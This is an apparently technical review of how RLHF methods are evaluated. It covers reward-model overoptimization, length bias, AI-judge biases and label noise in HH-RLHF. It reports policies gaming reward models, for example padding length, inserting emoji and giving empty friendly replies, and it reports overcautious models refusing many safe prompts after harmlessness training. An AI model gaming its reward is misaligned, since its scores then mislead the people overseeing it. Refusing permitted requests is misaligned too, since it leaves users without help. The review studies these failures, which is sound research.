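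Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

They explain this by considering a small change of size $\delta$ to the policy. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it initially grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. The reward has no such minimum at the starting policy, so it changes in proportion to $\delta$. For small changes, the reward therefore changes in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

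Earlier in the project, policies overdid harmlessness, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a person expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. A flat refusal is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score on an attack, so a policy can reach the top of that range quickly and gain little from further training. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

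### How true quality changes with KL

Human judges would be a better check than a second reward model, but measuring quality at many points during many training runs would take a very large number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human judgments, they could track the gold score throughout training.

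The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. (The second formula breaks down very close to the starting policy.) Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

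The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

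Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a proxy reward score can overstate improvement. The first is random error. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The true reward still rises, but by less than the proxy score. For the true reward to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy moves away from the data, which is the second reason. In their example, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps scoring length highly after extra length stops helping.

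In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. It acted like stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. The penalty that fixed RRHF's online version may likewise have only kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

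### Comparing methods at equal KL

These curves make a single score per method hard to interpret. Suppose two methods follow the same best-of-$n$ curve, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and the proxy reward equals $d$.

| KL | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.00 |

If two methods differ only in that one stops at a KL of 4 and the other at 16, the second has twice the proxy reward and a lower true reward. Comparing them at the same KL would show no difference. The main results in the RRHF paper list reward and perplexity but not KL, so a small lead over PPO could reflect a greater distance from the starting model.

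For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Each possible answer can be ranked by $u$, the share of the policy's answers that it outscores. If no scores are tied, selecting the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The formula comes from averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. For $n = 32$, the KL is $3.466 - 0.969$, or about 2.5 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). For $n = 1{,}000$, it is only 5.9 nats.

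The formula applies to sampling, where the model's weights stay fixed. A model fine-tuned on best-of-32 answers, as in RAFT, can end up closer to or further from its starting point than the formula predicts, especially after several rounds, so researchers have to use samples to measure its KL.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can affect behaviour a lot. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, where reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

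Comparing at equal KL works best for two settings of one method. For different methods, a full curve of held-out reward against KL is more informative than any single point because it shows each method's highest reward and the KL at which it occurs.

### How much optimization the data can support

The best stopping point depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL of $K$:

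$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. At a KL of 2.5, the first part of the limit is $2.24\sigma$. If true reward is normally distributed, the best of 32 answers averages $2.07\sigma$ above the mean, so best-of-32 with a perfect reward model would come close to that value.

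The second part holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers. They give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than the best covered answer that suits the prompt. Increasing $K$ beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ no longer raises the limit. If one answer in 1,000 suited a given prompt, this threshold would be a KL of about 5.8 for HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. This figure is an illustration rather than a recommended setting, because the theory treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, while a real reward model can learn patterns that carry over to answers it has not seen.

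Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reaches depends on the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57%.

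Returns diminish quickly under either of the better curves. With $p = 1$, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only 37%. The experiments used labels from a model and selected or reweighted existing answers, so the result still needs testing with human labels and trained policies.

### Length as a shortcut

Length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn and for a policy to exploit. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies this on three datasets, including the helpfulness part of RLCD. RLCD takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, but a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one.

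PPO raised the average answer length on RLCD from 59 tokens to 94. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared PPO with SFT within each range. Only 27% of the gain remained on RLCD. On questions from WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers written by a web-browsing model, 2% remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, 53% remained.

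They then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target $L$ is 120 tokens for RLCD, so a 60-token answer scores 0.5 and a 120-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. A panel of annotators simulated with OpenAI models compared the results with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts.

| Answers to RLCD prompts | Average length | Win rate over SFT |
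|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 94 | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 98 | 64% |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of 8 SFT answers | 117 | 52% |

Training on length alone did as well as training on a reward model fitted to 40,000 comparisons. The two longest sets of answers barely beat SFT, so the judges were not simply choosing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Padding an answer with repetition would move the policy far from the SFT model, so the penalty may push the policy to add description instead. A reward that contains no information about quality can therefore produce better answers, so a higher win rate for PPO does not show that the policy learned what people value from the reward model.

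The bias toward longer answers begins in the data, where the longer answer is preferred in 63% of RLCD pairs, and it grows during training. The reward model gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs, but when the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one. This was also true in most of the cases where the model gave the wrong answer a much higher score.

Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections. The next table shows how each trained policy did against ordinary PPO on RLCD.

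| Correction | Average length | Win rate over ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT) | 59 | 37% |
| Rescaled rewards | 82 | 41% |
| Heavier KL penalty | 97 | 43% |
| Penalty on length | 72 | 44% |
| Preference data balanced by length | 82 | 44% |
| Extra pairs with answers to the wrong prompt | 112 | 44% |
| Training the reward model on low-confidence pairs | 97 | 50% |

None of the corrections worked on all three datasets, and most lowered quality somewhat according to the simulated judges, though these may themselves be biased toward length. Balancing the data barely reduced the correlation between reward and length on RLCD, from 0.67 to 0.62. It worked much better on Stack Exchange questions, where the policy's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.

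*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that adding a length correction to the training objective of DPO-type methods changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores correlated negatively with answer length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not make answers longer. The answers still eventually started to look strange. Controlling for length on HH-RLHF would therefore address a major shortcut on the helpful prompts but miss the shortcuts that matter on adversarial prompts, such as refusing everything.

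### Whether a more accurate reward model helps

A more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to better answers. The reward model is trained to rank pairs of answers in a dataset, the policy is trained to raise the resulting score, and developers want good answers to new prompts. Researchers call the gap between these aims *objective mismatch*.

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often a model gives the better answer the highest score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared scores on RewardBench, the earliest of these benchmarks, with the quality of policies after RLHF, and found a negative correlation among the top reward models. Developers may have tuned their reward models to the benchmark, over-optimizing its score just as a policy can over-optimize a reward score.

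*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts, and in most of its tests a reward model must pick the one correct answer from four. The paper first tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-$n$ results by having 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same policy, on tasks including mathematics, coding and following instructions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

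The benchmark was much less useful for PPO. The same team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A very poor benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, close to DPO's average of 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies because those reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different range of prompts.

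The contrast makes sense. Best-of-$n$ uses a reward model to rank answers from a fixed policy, which is close to what the benchmark tests. PPO training changes the answers in response to the reward model's errors.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the distance between them. A reward model can give very low scores to nonsense and nearly equal scores, in the right order, to all the answers a policy is likely to write. Such a model is perfectly accurate, but it gives the policy almost no signal about how to improve.

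Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in reward among the policy's own answers. Reducing this variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 10 times longer. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a less accurate proxy could beat training on the true reward if the proxy's scores for the policy's answers varied more. The variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

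This argument applies to reward models used for training. A reward model used only to score finished policies doesn't need to produce a strong training signal, so greater accuracy should usually help. But it has to be accurate on the answers those policies write, and its remaining errors must not favour one training method over another. A general benchmark that measures how often the reward model picks the right answer out of four doesn't directly test either condition.

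### Errors that two reward models share

A held-out reward model does not correct for errors that it shares with the training reward model. To extend Gao and colleagues' model of random error to this case, suppose the true reward has a variance of 1, an error common to both reward models has a variance of 0.5, and each model also has its own error with a variance of 0.5. If training raises the first model's score by 4 points, the expected gain consists of 2 points of true reward, 1 point of shared error and 1 point of the model's own error. The held-out model will show a gain of 3 points, which is closer to the true gain but still 50% too high.

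A gap between the two scores is therefore evidence of over-optimization, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence against it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own split test, because both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers' choices. The same limitation applies even to Gao and colleagues' gold model, which had the same architecture as the proxies and had labelled their training data. The held-out model used to evaluate PRO also had much in common with the one used in training. In the SuperHF experiments, a held-out model gave its highest scores to a policy whose answers had become nearly interchangeable.

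An example from Bai and colleagues shows what a shared error could look like. A person asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The worse answer is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. Their reward models strongly favoured the worse answer. Anthropic's researchers had written it by hand, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data, so a second reward model trained on a different half of that data would have had no better chance to learn the difference.

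Using a different base model and different preference data for the held-out model should reduce the overlap, but only new human judgments can show how much error remains. Bai and colleagues collected some by asking crowdworkers to compare versions of a policy from different points in training. The workers preferred the later versions, but by significantly less than the reward model had predicted.

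Some of that shortfall came from a difference in what was being judged, rather than from exploited errors. The reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the workers' conversations, much of the discrepancy disappeared.

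## Where human and AI judges agree with the scores

The papers that introduced PRO, RAFT and RRHF each include a small human study, which gives some evidence of whether higher-scoring answers are better. People compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 also served as a judge in the PRO and RAFT papers.

None of the three papers gives a significance test for these verdicts, but the sign test is easy to apply. It leaves out the ties and treats every other verdict as a coin toss, which is what it would be if the two methods were equally good. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction. For 44 wins and 32 losses,

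$$p = 2\sum_{k=44}^{76} \binom{76}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{76} \approx 0.21,$$

so two equally good methods would produce a split like this about one time in five. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

The table gives wins, ties and losses for the model named first. The reward gaps are on a different scale in each paper, and the PRO counts were inferred from percentages.

| Comparison | Reward gap | People | p | GPT-4 | p |
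|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO and the chosen answers | not given | 18–45–17 | 1.0 | 88–7–65 | 0.07 |
| RAFT (32 answers) and PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 0.22 | 66–20–14 | <0.001 | 65–3–32 | 0.001 |
| RAFT (32 answers) and PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 0.13 | 44–24–32 | 0.21 | 69–3–28 | <0.001 |
| RAFT (32 answers) and RAFT (8 answers) | 0.15 | 40–36–24 | 0.06 | 48–15–37 | 0.28 |
| RRHF and PPO | 0.00 | 27–48–25 | 0.89 | | |
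| RRHF and the chosen answers | 0.21 | 59–30–11 | <0.001 | | |
| RRHF, second round and first round | 0.07 | 10–90–0 | 0.002 | | |

### PRO against the chosen answers

Song and colleagues compared PRO, trained on the original pairs, with the chosen answers in the test data. GPT-4 gave PRO 55% wins, 4% ties and 41% losses. Three human annotators gave it 22.5% wins, 56.25% ties and 21.25% losses.

The paper gives no sample size, but the human percentages for the four subsets are all multiples of 5%. That fits 20 prompts per subset, or 80 in all, with 18 wins, 45 ties and 17 losses. GPT-4's percentages are multiples of 2.5%, which fits the same 80 prompts judged once in each order.

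The human result is effectively a tie, although Song and colleagues describe both humans and GPT-4 as "significantly favoring PRO". If the inferred counts are right, PRO won one more comparison than it lost, and ten times as many prompts with the same percentages would still give a p-value of about 0.6. The result doesn't establish that the two sets of answers are equally good either, because with 80 prompts the 95% interval for PRO's margin runs from about −13 to +16 percentage points.

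GPT-4's preference is stronger but still not clearly significant. The p-value is 0.07 if all 160 verdicts are independent, but GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If it always gave the same verdict in both orders, the p-value would be about 0.2. If it often reversed itself, the lead could be significant, but the lead would then depend on the few pairs where the order made no difference.

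GPT-4's preferences also differed widely between subsets, which its average doesn't show. It preferred PRO by 77.5% to 22.5% on helpful-base, and the chosen answers by 60% to 27.5% on helpful-online. This makes sense if GPT-4 was judging quality, because Anthropic's later RLHF models wrote the helpful-online answers. The human verdicts show no significant difference on any subset. On the harmless prompts, where PRO had a large reward lead over other methods, the human percentages fit 4 wins, 11 ties and 5 losses for PRO.

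Song and colleagues take the judgments as support for their reward model. But their main results don't include a reward score for the chosen answers, so the judgments can't be compared with a difference in scores. They also didn't ask people to compare PRO with SFT, DPO or RRHF. The human study therefore provides very little evidence about PRO's lead over those methods, which is the paper's main claim.

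### RAFT and RRHF against PPO

Dong and colleagues used 100 random test prompts and divided the pairs of answers among seven people, who didn't know which model had written which answer. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

People clearly preferred RAFT to the PPO model with a KL weight of 0.1, by 66 to 14. They preferred it to the PPO model with a lighter KL penalty by only 44 to 32, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 preferred RAFT by 65 to 32 over the first PPO model and by 69 to 28 over the second, so unlike people, it favored RAFT slightly more against the model with the lighter penalty.

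Human raters preferred the PPO model with the lighter penalty, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.001, if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent). The reward model also scored that model slightly higher. GPT-4 favored the other model, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). GPT-4 probably missed a difference that was obvious to human raters, rather than preferring the model they liked less.

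Dong and colleagues conclude that the human and AI judgments are consistent with their automatic metrics. The judgments do point in the same direction as the metrics, since the 32-answer version of RAFT had the highest reward and did better in all six results. But half of those results are not significant, including two of the three from human judges.

Scores and human judgments match best in the RRHF paper. The version of RRHF that people judged had the same reward score as PPO, and Yuan and colleagues report 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO. The uncertainty is again about 14 points either way, so a modest difference would probably have gone undetected. People did not judge the higher-scoring version of RRHF, which was trained on randomly sampled answers, so its reward lead of 0.07 over PPO is untested against human judgment.

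The same people preferred RRHF's answers to the dataset's chosen answers by 59 to 11, while PRO's answers only tied with the chosen ones. RRHF may have done better because it started from Alpaca, whereas PRO started from the weaker LLaMA.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how often their raters agreed, using 30 pairs that every rater labelled. Two raters gave the same label 57.7% of the time and directly opposite labels 15.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other did not. A single human label is therefore noisy too, so an AI judge that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong.

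In both papers, human preference margins rose with the reward gap. RAFT's gaps of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.22 came with margins of 12, 16 and 52 votes. RRHF's gaps of 0, 0.07 and 0.21 came with margins of 2, 10 and 48. If the margins were ordered at random, both sets would match the order of the gaps one time in 36. This agreement is encouraging, although the margins of 12 and 16 are much too close to test the order.

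The size of the preference was harder to predict. Applied to RAFT's average lead of 0.22 over PPO, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer RAFT's answers about 55% of the time. They preferred them 76% of the time, counting ties as half a win. For RRHF against the chosen answers, the formula also gives 55%, while the human figure was 74%. These results don't contradict the reward model, because an average gap doesn't determine a win rate. People may also have valued something that had little effect on the model's scores. Both papers mention that their method's answers were more detailed.

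### GPT-4 as the judge in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than a reward model to compare methods on HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO. For test conversations with a single human message, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the chosen one.

DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen answers. It did about as well as, or better than, generating 128 answers from the SFT model and keeping the best. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a publicly available PPO model trained on this data, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. The experiment is good evidence that DPO improves on SFT, but it doesn't compare DPO with a working PPO model. When Xu and colleagues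 later trained one, GPT-4 and human raters both preferred its answers to DPO's.

The DPO paper compares GPT-4's judgments with people's, but only on summaries of Reddit posts. It pits summaries from each of three systems against summaries from PPO at its best sampling temperature. GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. One also asked it to consider conciseness, because with the simpler prompt GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

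| System compared with PPO | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 (simple prompt) | Win rate, GPT-4 (concise prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| SFT | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO with more random sampling | 17% | 13% | 12% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% to 86% of individual pairs, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also ranked the three systems in the same order as people did. However, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 rated PPO slightly ahead of DPO, while people preferred DPO. A judge can therefore match people on 70% of pairs and still pick the wrong winner when two methods are close.

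The check also made little use of ties. The instructions discouraged them, and only about 1% of human judgments were undecided. For dialogue, GPT-4 had to answer "A" or "B" to the question of which reply was more helpful. Agreement on summaries under these conditions is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges dialogue as people do, especially on attack prompts, where the more helpful reply may be the more harmful one. (The paper prints an example in which GPT-4 makes a mistake in judging two answers to "What is 7 plus 2?")

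Dong and colleagues' prompt has a similar limitation. They instruct GPT-4 to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but don't mention harm. GPT-4's verdicts in both papers are mostly about helpfulness, even though the training data also covers harmlessness.

### Known faults of AI judges

In the PRO study, GPT-4 differed from people most in declaring too few ties, and newer judges do the same. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. A fifth of the English prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. People called a tie on 13.8% of pairs for overall quality, 72.4% for truthfulness and 94.6% for safety.

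The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 68.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have matched it 66.0% of the time, and the other eleven judges did worse than that. The safety figure may not apply to the attacks in HH-RLHF, because the annotation guidelines excluded refusals. Only one annotator labeled each pair before a review, so some of the disagreement must be human noise.

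Declaring too few ties mainly skews the result when the judge favours one method in the pairs that people considered tied. If GPT-4 had agreed with people on every pair in the PRO study where they had a preference, and had given PRO 60% of the pairs they considered tied, PRO would have won by 56% to 44%, close to GPT-4's actual result. A slight bias towards longer answers, for example, could produce that whole lead.

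In the *PRIMEAPE* experiments, AI judges favoured longer answers more than people did, choosing them 64.9% of the time compared with 60.2% for people. On overall quality, the judges showed no excess preference for the longer answer when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but the excess was 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long. Longer answers often contain more, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that most of the judges they could test for self-preference favoured answers from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points.

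Judges' verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. On average, the twelve judges picked the first answer in both orders for 15.0% of pairs and the second answer in both orders for 4.2%. The best judges kept the same verdict after a swap about 87% of the time, and the worst only 31%. Strong models can also be inconsistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed its verdict after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts.

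By contrast, GPT-4 produced only 3 ties on 100 prompts in each of Dong and colleagues' comparisons with PPO. Opposite verdicts counted as ties, so it contradicted itself on at most 3 prompts. There were 15 ties when it compared two versions of RAFT. This fits earlier work, cited in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which found that position bias depends heavily on how far apart the answers are in quality. The order of the answers therefore affects the verdicts most when two methods are nearly equal, which is when researchers most need an accurate judge.

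Judges can also change their verdicts between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, and for one task 56% did. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, yet they tended to name a winner in direct comparisons. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

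These are probably high estimates for ordinary use. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of good answers that were close in quality. Their order also varied between trials, so some flips may be position bias. The study is small, and both judges come from one company.

### Which remedies work

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results, as the PRO and RAFT papers both did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" and calibrating it against human experts. For length bias, the paper cites a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that statistically adjusts win rates for length, but notes that the problem persists. Dong and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length and order but did not test whether the instruction worked.

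Taking the majority of repeated votes reduces the effect of random changes in a judge's verdicts. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable questions needed 15. When comparing whole methods by average win rate, it is usually better to spread the same number of votes over more prompts.

More votes or prompts won't remove a consistent bias, and adding other judges may not either. In the *PRIMEAPE* experiments, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 among the judges and 0.28 between judges and people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In more than half of these, the judges picked a winner and the person saw a tie. A majority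 vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

Asking the judge to explain its verdict also does little to guard against errors. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people a sample of the judges' written explanations without the answers being judged. When the verdict was wrong, readers could still infer it from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% pointed to the right verdict. Since the explanations coherently supported wrong verdicts, a consistent explanation is no sign that people would agree with the judge.

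The most useful safeguard is a set of human labels for the same kind of prompts and answers, which must allow ties and include close pairs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* cites over 80% agreement between strong judges and people on the benchmark MT-Bench, but that doesn't show that they would agree as often when comparing two similarly trained 7-billion-parameter models. Spangher and colleagues report 70% accuracy for their own judge.

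### When a reward gap predicts a preference

In the RAFT and RRHF papers, human judges favoured the higher-scoring model in all five comparisons with a reward gap, significantly so in three, and were close to evenly split in the one comparison without a gap. In each case, the scores came from one reward model on one set of prompts, and the policies still wrote ordinary, readable answers. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to expect people to prefer the higher-scoring model if the gap is among the larger ones in its paper.

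There is no fixed score gap above which judges agree with the scores. RAFT's lead over the PPO model with the heavier penalty was about an eighth of the average gap between chosen and rejected answers under its reward model. RRHF's lead over the chosen answers was nearly nine-tenths of the corresponding gap under its own reward model. Yet human judges favored the two methods by almost the same margin.

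A small gap in scores is weak evidence of which method people will prefer, and a typical human study is too small to settle the question. If 80 of 100 verdicts are not ties, a method needs at least 50 wins to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%, researchers would need about 780 non-tied verdicts. If half of the pairs are ties, as in the PRO and RRHF studies, that means nearly 1,600 prompts.

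A score far above all the others can be a warning. The version of RRHF that wrote friendly, empty replies scored far above every other model in its paper. In an early RAFT run, the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and the "#" symbol, and the policy soon inserted them at random in its text. Dong and colleagues noticed because the diversity scores of the selected answers fell quickly. They also found that their reward model was overconfident when it predicted a strong preference, even on the dataset's own pairs. When a new method scores far above the rest, people should read its answers before anyone uses the gap to predict which answers people will prefer.

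## What a high score on this data leaves out

A reward score can predict which of two answers people will pick and still be a poor measure of helpfulness and harmlessness. How well it measures them depends largely on how reliable the workers' labels are and what kinds of answers the workers compared.

### How often people agree on the labels

Bai and colleagues did not screen workers for agreement with anyone else. They later checked about 320 comparisons and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They suspected that this sample was harder than average, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it.

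Suppose every pair had a right answer, and researchers and workers each found it with probability $q$, making independent errors. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.75$. Each group would be wrong about a quarter of the time. In reality, many pairs probably have no right answer, and some errors are not independent. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, for example, and a reward model can learn that preference like any other.

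Estimates of how many labels are wrong differ widely. *RLTHF* trained a reward model on all the labels and found that it disagreed with 25% of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%, compared with 48% and 4% in two other human-labelled datasets. There are no known correct labels to check these estimates against, and a reward model that disagrees with a label may itself be wrong. In the *RLTHF* experiments, however, flipping the labels the model disagreed with raised DPO's win rate over SFT from 51.0% to 55.7%, which suggests that the flips corrected more errors than they introduced.

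Some labels may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) points out that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Each HH-RLHF pair records one worker's choice, so there is no majority verdict to recompute, and the figure is only weak evidence of how fragile its harm labels could be.

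### What the harmless subset contains

Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the chosen answers in the harmlessness data, about 4,200. Only 11.8% were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, by repeating the question, responding that it didn't understand or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had presumably chosen them because the alternative was worse.

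In one pair, a person claiming to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The chosen answer asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead. The rejected answer suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing.

One person labelled each answer. When a second person labelled 400 of them, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, which is only moderate agreement, but the share in each category hardly changed. The category shares are therefore fairly reliable, even though individual labels are uncertain.

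If 11.8% of the chosen answers in the harmless subset are good refusals, its 42,537 training pairs contain about 5,000 of them. An SFT model also imitates the other 37,500 chosen answers. If the test pairs resemble the training pairs, BLEU and ROUGE usually compare a clear refusal with a confused or harmful reference.

Some attackers ask for help with violent crimes, while others ask what the model would write in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. An average harmlessness score gives all these attacks the same weight.

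### How models trained on the data behave on other tests

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three older models without extensive safety training, so that any change in behaviour would come from HH-RLHF. They used SFT followed by DPO on three versions of the data: the helpful subsets alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset that excludes prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "old". They tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many with alarming wording, and 200 unsafe ones.

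| Model | Training data | Refused, safe | Refused, unsafe | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| | full | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| | filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| | full | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| | filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| | full | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
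| | filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Training on the attack data had an effect beyond that data's own test set. The trained models refused many more unsafe prompts and wrote less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of sentences for a model to continue. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic fell from 54% to 16% for GPT-2, and by 21 and 11 percentage points for the other two models.

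But the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts, and many of these apparent refusals were confused replies. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers, up from 0.1% with helpful-only training. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia answered with an apology for not understanding the question. The test counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so the figures for unsafe prompts probably overstate how often a model refused because a request was harmful. We would also expect apologetic confusion from a model that had imitated the failed answers in the harmless subset.

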